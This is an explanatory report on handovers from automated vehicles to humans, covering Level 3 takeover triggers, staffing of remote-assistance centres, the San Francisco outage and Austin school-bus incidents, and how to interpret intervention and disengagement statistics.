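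Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot could operate at up to 95 km/h in Germany. According to S&P Global (2026), Mercedes-Benz is expected to drop it from both the S-Class and the electric EQS this year, and BMW is discontinuing its Personal Pilot system in the revised 7 Series. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make Level 3 profitable. These systems cost €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently they worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. They also regularly switched themselves off, which customers disliked.

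China is cautiously moving in the other direction. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* describes the country's first two Level 3 approvals, granted on 15 December 2025 to electric saloons from the carmakers BAIC and Changan. The cars may drive themselves at up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing and up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing. At that stage, only approved organisations could operate them, but the public could book rides. TMTPost's *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行* (2026) reports that an industry ministry official said in October 2026 that a second round of approvals was under way.

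Volkswagen has a permit to test a Level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). General Motors plans to introduce an "eyes-off" system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*).

### What triggers the requests

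The published limits of these cars are mostly rules about speed, place, weather and the driver. A request can have three kinds of basis:

| Basis | Examples | Does it need a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The approved road ends; the driver unbuckles her belt | No |
| Observed condition | Heavy rain; missing lane markings; roadworks | Possibly, to recognise the condition |
| Learned score | The camera image is unlike the training data | Yes |

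Readers from outside the field are most likely to misread the middle row. A neural network may determine whether lane markings are missing, even though "missing lane markings" sounds like a fixed rule. The network's output still isn't a novelty score, because it describes the road rather than how familiar the image is.

People's Daily describes fixed rules for the Chinese cars, which issue a takeover request if the driver closes her eyes for a long time, leaves the seat or unfastens the belt. The system works only with a stable network connection and satellite positioning. Mercedes-Benz has been less specific about road conditions. Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025) tells dealers that new software for 114 cars will make Drive Pilot available more often, including in certain construction zones, but doesn't describe the trigger logic. The improvement could have come from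 a relaxed rule, a better perception network or a higher threshold on a novelty score.

None of these accounts mentions a learned novelty or failure score. The cars may still use one, since a maker has little reason to describe it in a press briefing or a dealer notice. Under the United Nations regulation, the maker does have to list in its approval documents the types of situation that lead to a request for the driver to take over, and the car must record a reason for each request. But the recorded reason can be as broad as "unplanned event", which could cover fog, roadworks or an alarm from a novelty score.

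China's new safety standard for Level 3 and 4 vehicles, mandatory from 1 July 2027, sets requirements for when a car must begin a minimum-risk strategy, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*. This may make the triggers more consistent, though such requirements don't by themselves oblige makers to publish them.

### The weaknesses of a human fallback

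The best reason to hand an unfamiliar situation to the driver is that a person can make sense of scenes no engineer anticipated, such as a farmer waving traffic around a loose horse. However, it is difficult to get the driver involved in time.

Silent failures are the most serious weakness, because a car that doesn't detect a problem sends no takeover request. In October 2025 a Changan car in assisted-driving mode hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi Province, killing a family of three. According to City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability*, the car failed to detect the trailer, and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation mainly blamed the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. The car was Level 2, and an undetected trailer is even more dangerous at Level 3,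 where the driver is allowed to look away.

Drivers can't respond to a handover request that the trigger fails to send. If the car sends a timely request in 80% of dangerous situations and drivers handle 95% of those requests well, handovers resolve 76% of the situations. Perfect drivers would raise that to 80%, and resolving the other 20% would require better detection.

False requests create a second difficulty, and reducing them creates a third. At the false-alarm rate in the threshold example, one every 6.7 hours, a driver who uses the system for an hour a day gets about one false request a week. If a real need arises once in 200 hours, about 30 out of 31 requests are false, and she may learn to touch the wheel, glance up and go back to her email. Suppose engineers raise the threshold until false requests also come once in 200 hours, and the gate still catches every real need. Half the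 requests are now real, but she gets a request of either kind only every 100 days, so she has almost no practice at taking over.

The evidence for this loss of readiness is indirect. The meta-analysis and the simulator models both found that repetition matters, but the meta-analysis compared drivers who had or had not already faced a takeover in the same experiment, so the gap was only minutes or hours. A driver who last took over months ago may do worse than either group. It is also plausible that frequent false requests will lead drivers to ignore real ones, which fits the Auto GCAS pilot's warning about false pull-ups. But commuters differ from pilots, and the customers who disliked Level 3 systems that kept switching off may have minded the inconvenience more than the risk.

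### Driver monitoring, earlier warnings and stopping unaided

Driver monitoring checks whether the driver is ready to take over. Under the United Nations regulation, the car must send a takeover request if the driver is out of the seat for more than a second. It must also have detected at least two signs that she is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns her, and after 15 seconds of warning it must send a takeover request.

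Under these limits, if a driver falls asleep immediately after the last sign of availability, the car may take 30 seconds to notice, warn her for 15 and wait another 10 before it starts to stop. At 130 km/h, it would cover about 2 km in those 55 seconds. Makers can choose shorter limits. China's standard also requires Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is ready, according to Qazinform's *China releases safety standards for autonomous vehicles*. But a driver can count as available without paying attention to the road, because someone absorbed in a film also blinks and moves her head.

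A lower threshold on the novelty score could trigger a milder warning before a takeover request is justified. The car might slow slightly, pause the film and prompt the driver to look at the road, without handing over control. A false warning takes a few seconds of the driver's attention, so engineers can tolerate more of them. The early warning also gives the driver time to understand the scene, which the sequence in the regulation doesn't measure. Drivers could still start to ignore these warnings if they come every few minutes, so the warnings need their own hourly limit.

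A car that can stop unaided is the strongest reply, because it covers the driver who doesn't respond. But the automatic stop begins only after a takeover request or a detected failure, so it doesn't help with failures the system doesn't detect. It also protects a sleeping driver better than a confused one, because a driver who takes the wheel cancels the stop whether or not she has understood the situation. Slowing the car before the handover reduces the harm a confused driver can do. The stop itself can also injure someone, as the Cruise crash showed.

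Stopping reliably also takes hardware that keeps working when a part fails. Changan's approved car has backups for its sensors, power, brakes, steering and other critical systems. According to WardsAuto, Mercedes-Benz's new supervised system would need fully redundant steering, braking and power to reach Level 3. That equipment adds to the cost of systems that S&P Global already considers too expensive for what they offer drivers.

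## Staffing remote assistance for a fleet

Driverless taxis get human help from remote assistants, who sit in an operations centre and answer the cars' requests. Each assistant serves many cars, so help depends on an assistant being free when a request arrives.

Much of the public detail comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Interiano (2026) answered for the driverless-truck company Aurora in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, and Ryan McNamara answered for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company.

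### From a request to an answer

According to Waymo's letter, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context may help. Software passes the request to an available assistant certified for that type of task. The tasks range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car checks a suggested path against current conditions and may follow, delay or reject it. In one example, the car waited before taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. After answering, the assistant returns to a common pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

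The car's own system keeps control throughout. Waymo's cars also send requests as an extra safeguard when they could confidently proceed, so a request doesn't prove that the car was stuck. The company says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

Remote assistants take seconds on average to answer, including the time they need to look at the scene. The median one-way transmission delay is about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. A round trip to a centre abroad therefore takes about 0.2 seconds longer, which is short compared with the time a person needs to understand a junction.

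Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. The 70 include a team in the United States that deals with collisions and the police, so fewer than 70 are free for routine questions. Filling one seat around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, so 70 seats need 294 people before allowing for holidays and training.

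### What remote staff may do

The seven companies give their remote staff different powers. The delays in the table come from the letters and from follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

| Company | What remote staff may do | Remote driving | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | No | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
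| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short distance | Up to 10 mph | Undisclosed |
| Aurora | Advise | No | Undisclosed |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | No | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Approve plans, suggest paths | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | No | 200 ms |

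Tesla is the exception in letting its staff drive the car directly, though only as a last resort. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). Tesla allows this so that it can quickly move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it.

Latency matters more in remote driving because the driver steers using delayed video. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travels 1.3 m in that time at 10 mph and 8.7 m at 65 mph, which is a good reason to set a low speed limit for remote driving.

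Waymo says it has never used remote driving, and contrasts itself with other American and Chinese companies. But it has a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Aurora and Zoox both say that their vehicles stay safe if no remote assistant answers. An Aurora truck would perform a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, and a Zoox robotaxi can pull over by itself. In both designs, the automatic stop protects people but can still block a road, and the assistant's main job is to get the vehicle moving again.

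None of this shows that a learned novelty score triggers the requests. Aurora mentions triggers "in certain scenarios", such as an unusual road closure, and Motional mentions ambiguous or novel situations. Either description could fit a fixed rule, a classifier with low confidence or a novelty score. Some known requests suggest a more specific trigger than novelty. For example, one Waymo car sent a question about whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals, which a novelty score alone can't produce because it doesn't identify what is unusual.

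### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of busy assistants, called the load, is the request rate multiplied by the handling time. The companies declined to give their request rates, so the figures here are invented. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each takes 30 seconds to handle, the load is

3,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 assistants

A centre with exactly 25 assistants would still have an ever-growing queue, because requests arrive irregularly and time that an assistant spends idle in a quiet minute can't be used in a busy one. The next table uses Erlang C, a standard queueing formula that assumes requests arrive independently and handling times vary widely around their average.

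| Assistants | Share of time busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 96% | 78% | 23 s |
| 28 | 89% | 46% | 4.6 s |
| 30 | 83% | 25% | 1.5 s |
| 35 | 71% | 4% | 0.1 s |

A few spare assistants greatly reduce waiting. Certifying assistants only for particular tasks loses some of this benefit because it divides the pool. If the 30 assistants worked in two groups of 15, each able to handle only half the requests, 40% of requests would wait and the average wait would rise from 1.5 to 4.8 seconds.

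The gate's threshold determines much of the load. If each false alarm became a 30-second request, 3,000 cars would keep 900 assistants busy at 36 false alarms per car per hour, the rate in the earlier threshold example. At one false alarm per car every 6.7 hours, they would need fewer than four. An engineer should therefore calculate how many assistants a threshold would require before choosing it.

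Companies can also reduce the load by improving the driving system. Motional reports in its letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in early 2026, after the cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These are shares of all interactions, so they don't show how far the total fell.

### When many cars need help at once

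If requests were independent, the 3,000 cars would keep about 25 assistants busy, give or take five, and would very rarely need more than 45. But the cars run the same software, so a dark traffic light that pushes one car's novelty score over the threshold will probably do the same to the next car at that junction. A power cut can darken hundreds of junctions within minutes. Snow, a street festival or a faulty software update could also trigger many requests at once.

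Suppose an outage leaves 500 cars each sending a request every three minutes, and each request takes 60 seconds because the scene is confusing. The load is

500 × 60 / 180 = 167 assistants

This load is nearly seven times the normal one and comes from a sixth of the fleet. If only 70 assistants are available, they can answer 70 of the 167 requests that arrive each minute. The queue eventually stops growing because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If each car drives for two minutes between an answer and its next request, it waits about five minutes for every answer, including the minute the assistant spends on it. The car is then stationary more than two-thirds of the time, possibly in a junction, where it may create another confusing scene for the cars behind it.

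On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days later, explains that the company's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came so close together that they created a backlog.

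A filing to California's utilities regulator by Waymo (2026) gives more detail:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 PM | First signal outages; no notable problems for the cars in the first hours |
| About 3 PM | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service |

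Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that it can't always tell whether a car really needed help.

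The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently confusing the number of stops with the number of cars. But its count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with Waymo's percentage. SFCTA also reported that at least three cars hindered emergency services, which Waymo's filing does not describe. They delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

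Accounts differ on when the trouble began. Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, said at a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars started almost immediately. According to The Voice of San Francisco, her department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. So the same event overloaded both the queue for the cars and the hotline for people trying to get them moved.

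The outage is good evidence that requests can arrive together and exceed what the available staff can handle. We can't draw conclusions about novelty scores from it, because Waymo hasn't explained what triggers a confirmation request, and a fixed rule requiring confirmation at some dark signals would have produced the same spike. Cars that could usually cross by themselves stopped because they had to wait for permission. Waymo says its cars recognised the signals in the vast majority of cases, so failed recognition was not the problem.

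Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the missing context and reduces its requests. This replaces hundreds of separate answers with one, but a mistake in it would affect every car in the region.

Reducing the number of active cars works whatever caused the rise in requests. In the invented example, 70 assistants could support at most 210 cars that each send a 60-second request every three minutes, so the operator would have to park the other 290. According to Zoox's letter, the company tracks how busy its assistants are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre. These measures work best if they start automatically when the load rises, because a car already stuck in a junction is much harder to park.

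Designers also need to decide what a car does when no operator answers. A car that requests help 50 m before a dark junction can wait at the kerb, but one that requests it at the stop line blocks the lane. Engineers can estimate peak demand for operators by running the trigger on recordings from unusual days and counting how many cars would request help in the same minute.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, said the outage showed the need to regulate it. California has passed a law, AB 1777, that lets first responders order driverless cars to avoid an emergency area. At the March hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood said the law requires 30 seconds and contrasted that with the roughly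 50 minutes on hold.

### Choosing which robot to help first

When there are too few assistants, someone has to choose which robots wait. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied this choice in *Fleet-DAgger* as the problem of allocating M people among a much larger number N of robots, where each person can help one robot at a time. All the robots run the same policy, and the people's corrections become training data for it.

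At each step, the algorithm gives every robot a priority score and assigns free helpers to the robots with the highest scores. A helper stays with a robot for a minimum time to avoid constant switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a helper is free.

Their preferred rule, called C.U.R., ranks robots by three criteria in order:

1. *Constraint violation*: the robot has failed in a way that only a person can fix, such as falling over.
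2. *Uncertainty*: the policy is unsure what to do, as measured by disagreement within an ensemble or, for a choice among a few discrete actions, by the spread of one classifier's probabilities.
3. *Risk*: a separate network predicts that the robot is likely to violate a constraint.

The table compares this with a rule that puts uncertain robots first, for an invented fleet of four robots.

| Robot | State | Rank under C.U.R. | Rank with uncertainty first |
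|---|---|---|---|
| A | Has fallen over | 1 | 3 |
| B | Very uncertain | 2 | 1 |
| C | Fairly uncertain | 3 | 2 |
| D | Certain, but likely to fall | 4 | No help |

When two helpers are available, C.U.R. assigns them to A and B. The other rule assigns them to B and C, which leaves A lying on the floor.

Hoque and colleagues judge the rules by *return on human effort*:

ROHE = (M/N) · total reward / (1 + total human time)

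Suppose 10 people support 100 robots and each completed task earns a reward of 1. If the fleet completes 2,000 tasks with 999 steps of human help, the return is 0.1 × 2,000/1,000, or 0.2. If it completes 3,000 tasks with 2,999 steps, the return is only 0.1, even though the fleet has done more work. The measure is useful when the main concern is how much human time the fleet uses, but it doesn't account for harm unless the reward does. The paper mentions minimising constraint violations as an alternative goal where safety is critical.

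The researchers compared C.U.R. with four other rules on 100 simulated robots. The three benchmark tasks involved a walking humanoid, a four-legged robot and a hand that turns a cube. C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the other rules. The researchers also ran a physical test in which two people helped four robot arms push blocks over the internet. They concluded that the choice of which robot to help significantly affects the fleet's performance. But the physical test had only two robots per person, compared with Waymo's 43 cars per assistant, so it doesn't show how well the method would work in a large real fleet.

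During an initial period, C.U.R. leaves failed robots idle so that people can spend their time teaching the policy. This would be unacceptable for a car stopped in a junction, even though a fallen robot in a simulator can wait.

A single-model novelty score could replace the ensemble in this ranking, though the paper doesn't test that with continuous actions. Novelty alone would be a poor measure of urgency. A car at the kerb beside a carnival float may have a higher score than one stopped in front of a fire station, but the second car needs help first. An operator could rank requests by how much harm a delay could cause, with blocked emergency routes at the top and questions the car can resolve alone at the bottom.

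The order in which staff answer requests can also matter, because cars can block one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis in the San Francisco outage were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each request as independent may direct staff to a car that can't move until the one ahead of it does.

Two more recent systems described above could also save human time. Sirius-Fleet, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, reduces the number of requests for help as the robots improve. Operators could use the progress predictions from Jiang and colleagues' tunnel-exploration gate to rank a fleet's robots by how much they would gain from help, and so avoid assigning people to robots they can't help.

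### When the assistant gives the wrong answer

On the morning of 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

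All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, and his office argues that this case casts doubt on the claim. The assurance is more convincing when the car can check the advice itself. If an assistant suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and refuse. But the car asked about the bus because its own system had not settled the answer. It had no equally good way to check the reply, and the road ahead was physically clear.

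Markey's office also asks whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated images. Neither explanation looks strong so far. The assistant worked in Michigan, not overseas, and a normal delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter because the stop arms stayed out until after the car had moved. The video may still have been frozen or unclear, and investigators have not yet determined the cause.

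The case also doesn't explain the wider problem with school buses. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes before Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025. The recall updated the software of 3,067 vehicles, and the January incident happened after it was announced. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that investigators are also looking at a pass on 25 March. In its preliminary account, the NTSB attributes a wrong answer to an assistant only in the 12 January case.

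A car could combine the assistant's answer with its own estimate instead of simply obeying. Suppose assistants wrongly answer "No" to 2% of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" to 98% of the others. If the car's own estimate was 50% that the signals were active, a "No" reduces it to 2%. If the estimate was 95%, a "No" reduces it only to

0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 28%

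At 28%, the car should stay where it is. This calculation needs a well-calibrated estimate, which a raw novelty score doesn't provide.

A simpler rule would let one assistant keep the car stopped but require two to agree before it passes a possible school bus. If each assistant independently made a mistake in 2% of cases, both would be wrong in 0.04%. The real figure would be higher, because the same blurred image could mislead both. The rule would require few extra staff. If 3,000 cars each sent one such question every ten hours, a second 30-second answer to each question would occupy 2.5 more assistants.

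## Reading intervention records as evidence of reliability

The Austin school bus case became public because federal investigators looked into it. Most handovers are recorded only in a company's log, and outsiders see a yearly total at best. Such totals are hard to use as a measure of reliability because each kind of record counts something different.

| Record | What one entry is | Exposure given | What it leaves out |
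|---|---|---|---|
| California disengagement report (until 2026) | A safety-related takeover during testing | Miles | Commercial driving |
| US federal crash report | A crash with the automated system in use | None | Near misses and handovers that worked |
| Remote assistance log | A request or a session | Known only to the company | Failures for which the vehicle never asked for help |
| Robot-learning log | A correction by a person or fallback | Steps or runs | Mistakes that nobody flagged |

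Robot-learning logs come closest to a test of a handover trigger, because researchers can rerun a task and count failures with and without intervention. These logs are still incomplete. For example, they omit disagreements between the learned policy and the reference policy that SafeDAgger's classifier missed.

### What California counted as a disengagement

From 2014 until this year, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements annually to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car without a driver, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

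Under this wording, a driver who took over to park for lunch had nothing to report. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* later described the same rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies may also have interpreted the rule differently, and one that reported every precautionary deactivation would look worse than one that reported only emergencies.

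Each entry gave the type of road, the cause in plain language and who started the disengagement. Knowing who started it helps in judging a gate, because a handover started by the car means some kind of alarm worked, while a driver taking over before any alarm may mean the gate missed a failure. The rule did not require a score, a threshold or an estimate of what the car would have done next.

The latest full set of reports covers December 2024 to November 2025. Companies drove over 9 million test miles in that period (California DMV, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles*, 2026), up from about 4.5 million a year earlier (California DMV, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders*, 2025). The company figures below come from the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, which tallied the department's data in *New CA DMV Numbers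 Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, previous year | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

The three companies' miles add up to only about half of the state total. The rest came from other companies or from testing that the tally leaves out.

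Zoox's average is based on only 20 events, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles. Waymo's interval is about 17,000 to 22,000 miles, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two companies. Different routes, drivers or reporting habits could still explain it, and the department says it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

Nuro's rate of disengagements per mile tripled in a year. Consumer Watchdog, which opposes a ballot measure by Nuro's partner Uber, treats this as evidence that the technology isn't ready. That may be right, but the rate could also have risen because Nuro moved its tests to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful.

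The reports also left out most of the driving, because companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that its cars drive more than 4 million autonomous miles a week across the country, which is more than its reported test miles for the whole year. In 2024 the California Legislature passed a bill to extend the reports to commercial service, but the governor vetoed it (*Assembly Bill No. 3061*, 2024).

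### The new reports of 2026

On 28 April 2026 California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower ones. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said the old reports had not provided meaningful safety insights. The table is based on the DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026).

| What companies report | Testing with a driver | Testing without a driver | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
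| Crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Miles driven | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hard braking | Yes | Yes | No |
| System failures that lead to a takeover | Yes | No | Yes, where a person takes over |
| Immobilised vehicles | No | Yes | Yes |

Monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September.

A system failure here is a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including one that degrades its performance. Precautionary takeovers no longer count, so if the new totals are lower than the old ones, the changed definition may be the only reason. It is also unclear whether a novelty alarm counts when every component is working and only the scene is unfamiliar.

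The hard-braking report could reveal some missed failures. Under the department's February proposal, an event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph (56 km/h) or more. If a gate detects an obstacle too late to stop the car gently, the braking probably meets these criteria. But a false alarm that makes the fallback brake hard produces the same entry.

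The list doesn't include the number of remote assistance requests. However, companies that test or operate vehicles without a driver must describe their remote assistance in a safety case, the structured argument that supports a permit. According to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, they must state what triggers a request and how quickly staff respond. The regulator may therefore learn whether a novelty score helps trigger requests, even if the public doesn't.

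### Crash reports

Crash reports come closer to measuring harm. The federal regulator NHTSA collects them under a 2021 standing order that covers crashes where the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. A crash is therefore still recorded if the car hands over to its driver two seconds before the collision. California's new crash reports follow the June 2025 version of this order. The state's older rule covered any collision in testing that caused damage, injury or death, and the DMV had received 915 reports under it by 9 January 2026 (California DMV (2026)).

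A crash can result from a false alarm as well as from a missed failure. For example, if the gate hands over control unnecessarily and the car stops in its lane, a lorry may hit it from behind. A missed failure can also leave no crash report, as when a car runs a red light and hits nothing.

The written account of each crash can help separate these cases, but companies may ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. Waymo and Zoox say in their letters that they don't ask for this.

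### Four reasons for a falling intervention rate

Suppose a delivery company logs 1,000 robot runs in spring and 1,000 in autumn, and its reported interventions fall from 120 to 60. Any one of four changes would produce that drop.

| | Spring | Higher threshold | Better policy | Easier routes | Narrower definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that would fail without help | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
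| Failures with a timely alarm | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 80 | 30 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Actual handovers | 120 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **Reported interventions** | **120** | **60** | **60** | **60** | **60** |
| **Missed failures** | **10** | **20** | **5** | **5** | **10** |

Raising the threshold halves the number of interventions but doubles the number of missed failures. The staff who answer the alarms might think the gate had improved, because half of its alarms are now real, up from a third in spring.

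A better policy and easier routes can produce the same numbers, so you can't tell from even a complete count which one was responsible. To find out, the company could run the spring policy on the autumn routes in simulation, or compare the two seasons street by street. A narrower definition of an intervention also lowers the count, without any change on the pavement.

In a test car, the safety driver's caution determines when control changes hands, as the threshold does in a system that uses a learned score. A company that tells its drivers to wait a second longer before taking over will report fewer disengagements with the same software.

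Fewer interventions also went with more failures in the peg experiment described earlier, where LazyDAgger's gate called the human less often than SafeDAgger's.

### Should companies publish their request rates?

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their vehicles need remote help, and his office reports that all seven refused to say. Aurora wrote only that the frequency varies. Tesla did not answer the question. Waymo called the raw number of requests "not material" to understanding its system, partly because, it said, the cars resolve most requests before anyone answers. May Mobility argued that companies don't define the figures in a standard way, so publishing them could mislead. Waymo and May Mobility also called the figures confidential business information.

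A dispute over the robotaxi company Cruise supports the companies' argument about raw counts. In November 2023, the New York Times reported that Cruise staff had intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, replied that this was how often the cars opened a remote session. He said many sessions ended before a person looked at them, because the cars requested help before it was certain that they needed it. According to Vogt, the cars were under remote assistance for 2–4% of their driverless operating time.

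Both figures could be true. At an average of 10 mph, a car that opens a session every 4 miles does so every 24 minutes, so sessions that take up 2–4% of the time would last about 30 to 60 seconds each. Readers might think the car can barely drive if they see only the distance between sessions, or that it hardly needs help if they see only the percentage of time.

But this is a reason for companies to publish more numbers rather than withhold them all. Markey also asked what share of sessions led to human input that changed the driving plan. That share would distinguish a car that requests help as a precaution from one that depends on it, but no company gave it. Waymo also says in its letter that its requests per mile have fallen materially, which nobody outside the company can check. It warns that the data would give competitors deep insights into its engineering progress, which is hard to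 reconcile with calling the raw count immaterial.

Markey's office argues that the public needs figures on requests for remote help to judge how autonomous the cars are, especially Tesla's, which staff can drive remotely. Safety is a stronger reason for disclosure, because comparing the request rate with other published figures could reveal that a company has raised its threshold for requesting help. If requests fall while crashes and immobilised vehicles per mile rise, that threshold may be too high.

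A request rate published alone could do harm, since a company could improve it simply by making its cars ask less often. A sensible minimum would therefore be four yearly figures with common definitions:

- requests per 1,000 miles
- the share that a person answered
- the share that changed the driving plan
- immobilised vehicles per 1,000 miles

Trade secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold a breakdown by city and hour than to withhold yearly totals like these. Companies could report more detailed data confidentially to a regulator. Aurora, Tesla and Waymo offered to discuss the matter further, and Aurora and Tesla asked for a way to protect proprietary information.

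### What a log needs for testing a gate

The companies say they keep detailed logs. Aurora starts recording when an assistant opens the assistance tool, May Mobility adds every suggestion from its assistants to the vehicle's log, and Tesla audits a selection of sessions each week. These logs are well suited to checking the assistants' work but less suited to checking the gate. A recording that starts when a person opens a tool may miss requests the vehicle settled earlier, and an assistant's log contains nothing about failures that raised no request.

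To test a gate, an engineer needs a log with the following:

- The score and the threshold at each alarm, with the software version. Scores from ordinary driving are also necessary, so that the engineer can work out how many alarms another threshold would have raised.
- The outcome, including whether the help changed what the vehicle did.
- A random sample of alarms that the company left unanswered, where this was safe, or replayed in simulation from the moment of the alarm.
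- Failures without an alarm. Crashes, hard braking and complaints reveal some of them, and staff can look for others by reviewing a random sample of quiet runs.
- The miles or hours driven, divided by type of road, weather and time of day.

A fairly small sample can be enough to estimate how many alarms were false. Suppose a fleet raises 600 alarms in a month and engineers replay 100 of them, chosen at random, in simulation. If the policy would have succeeded in 70, about 420 of the 600 were false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 360 to 470. The estimate depends on how accurately the simulator predicts how people and other vehicles would have reacted.

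### What zero missed failures can prove

The rate of missed failures is harder to estimate because they are rare. Suppose staff review 1,000 randomly chosen runs and find no missed failure. If the true rate is p per run, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.3%. A higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

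The shortcut is called the *rule of three*. After n runs with no event, the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Runs without a missed failure | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A limit of 0.3% can still allow many failures. Waymo provides more than 400,000 paid trips a week, and at that volume a rate of 0.3% would mean 1,200 missed failures a week.

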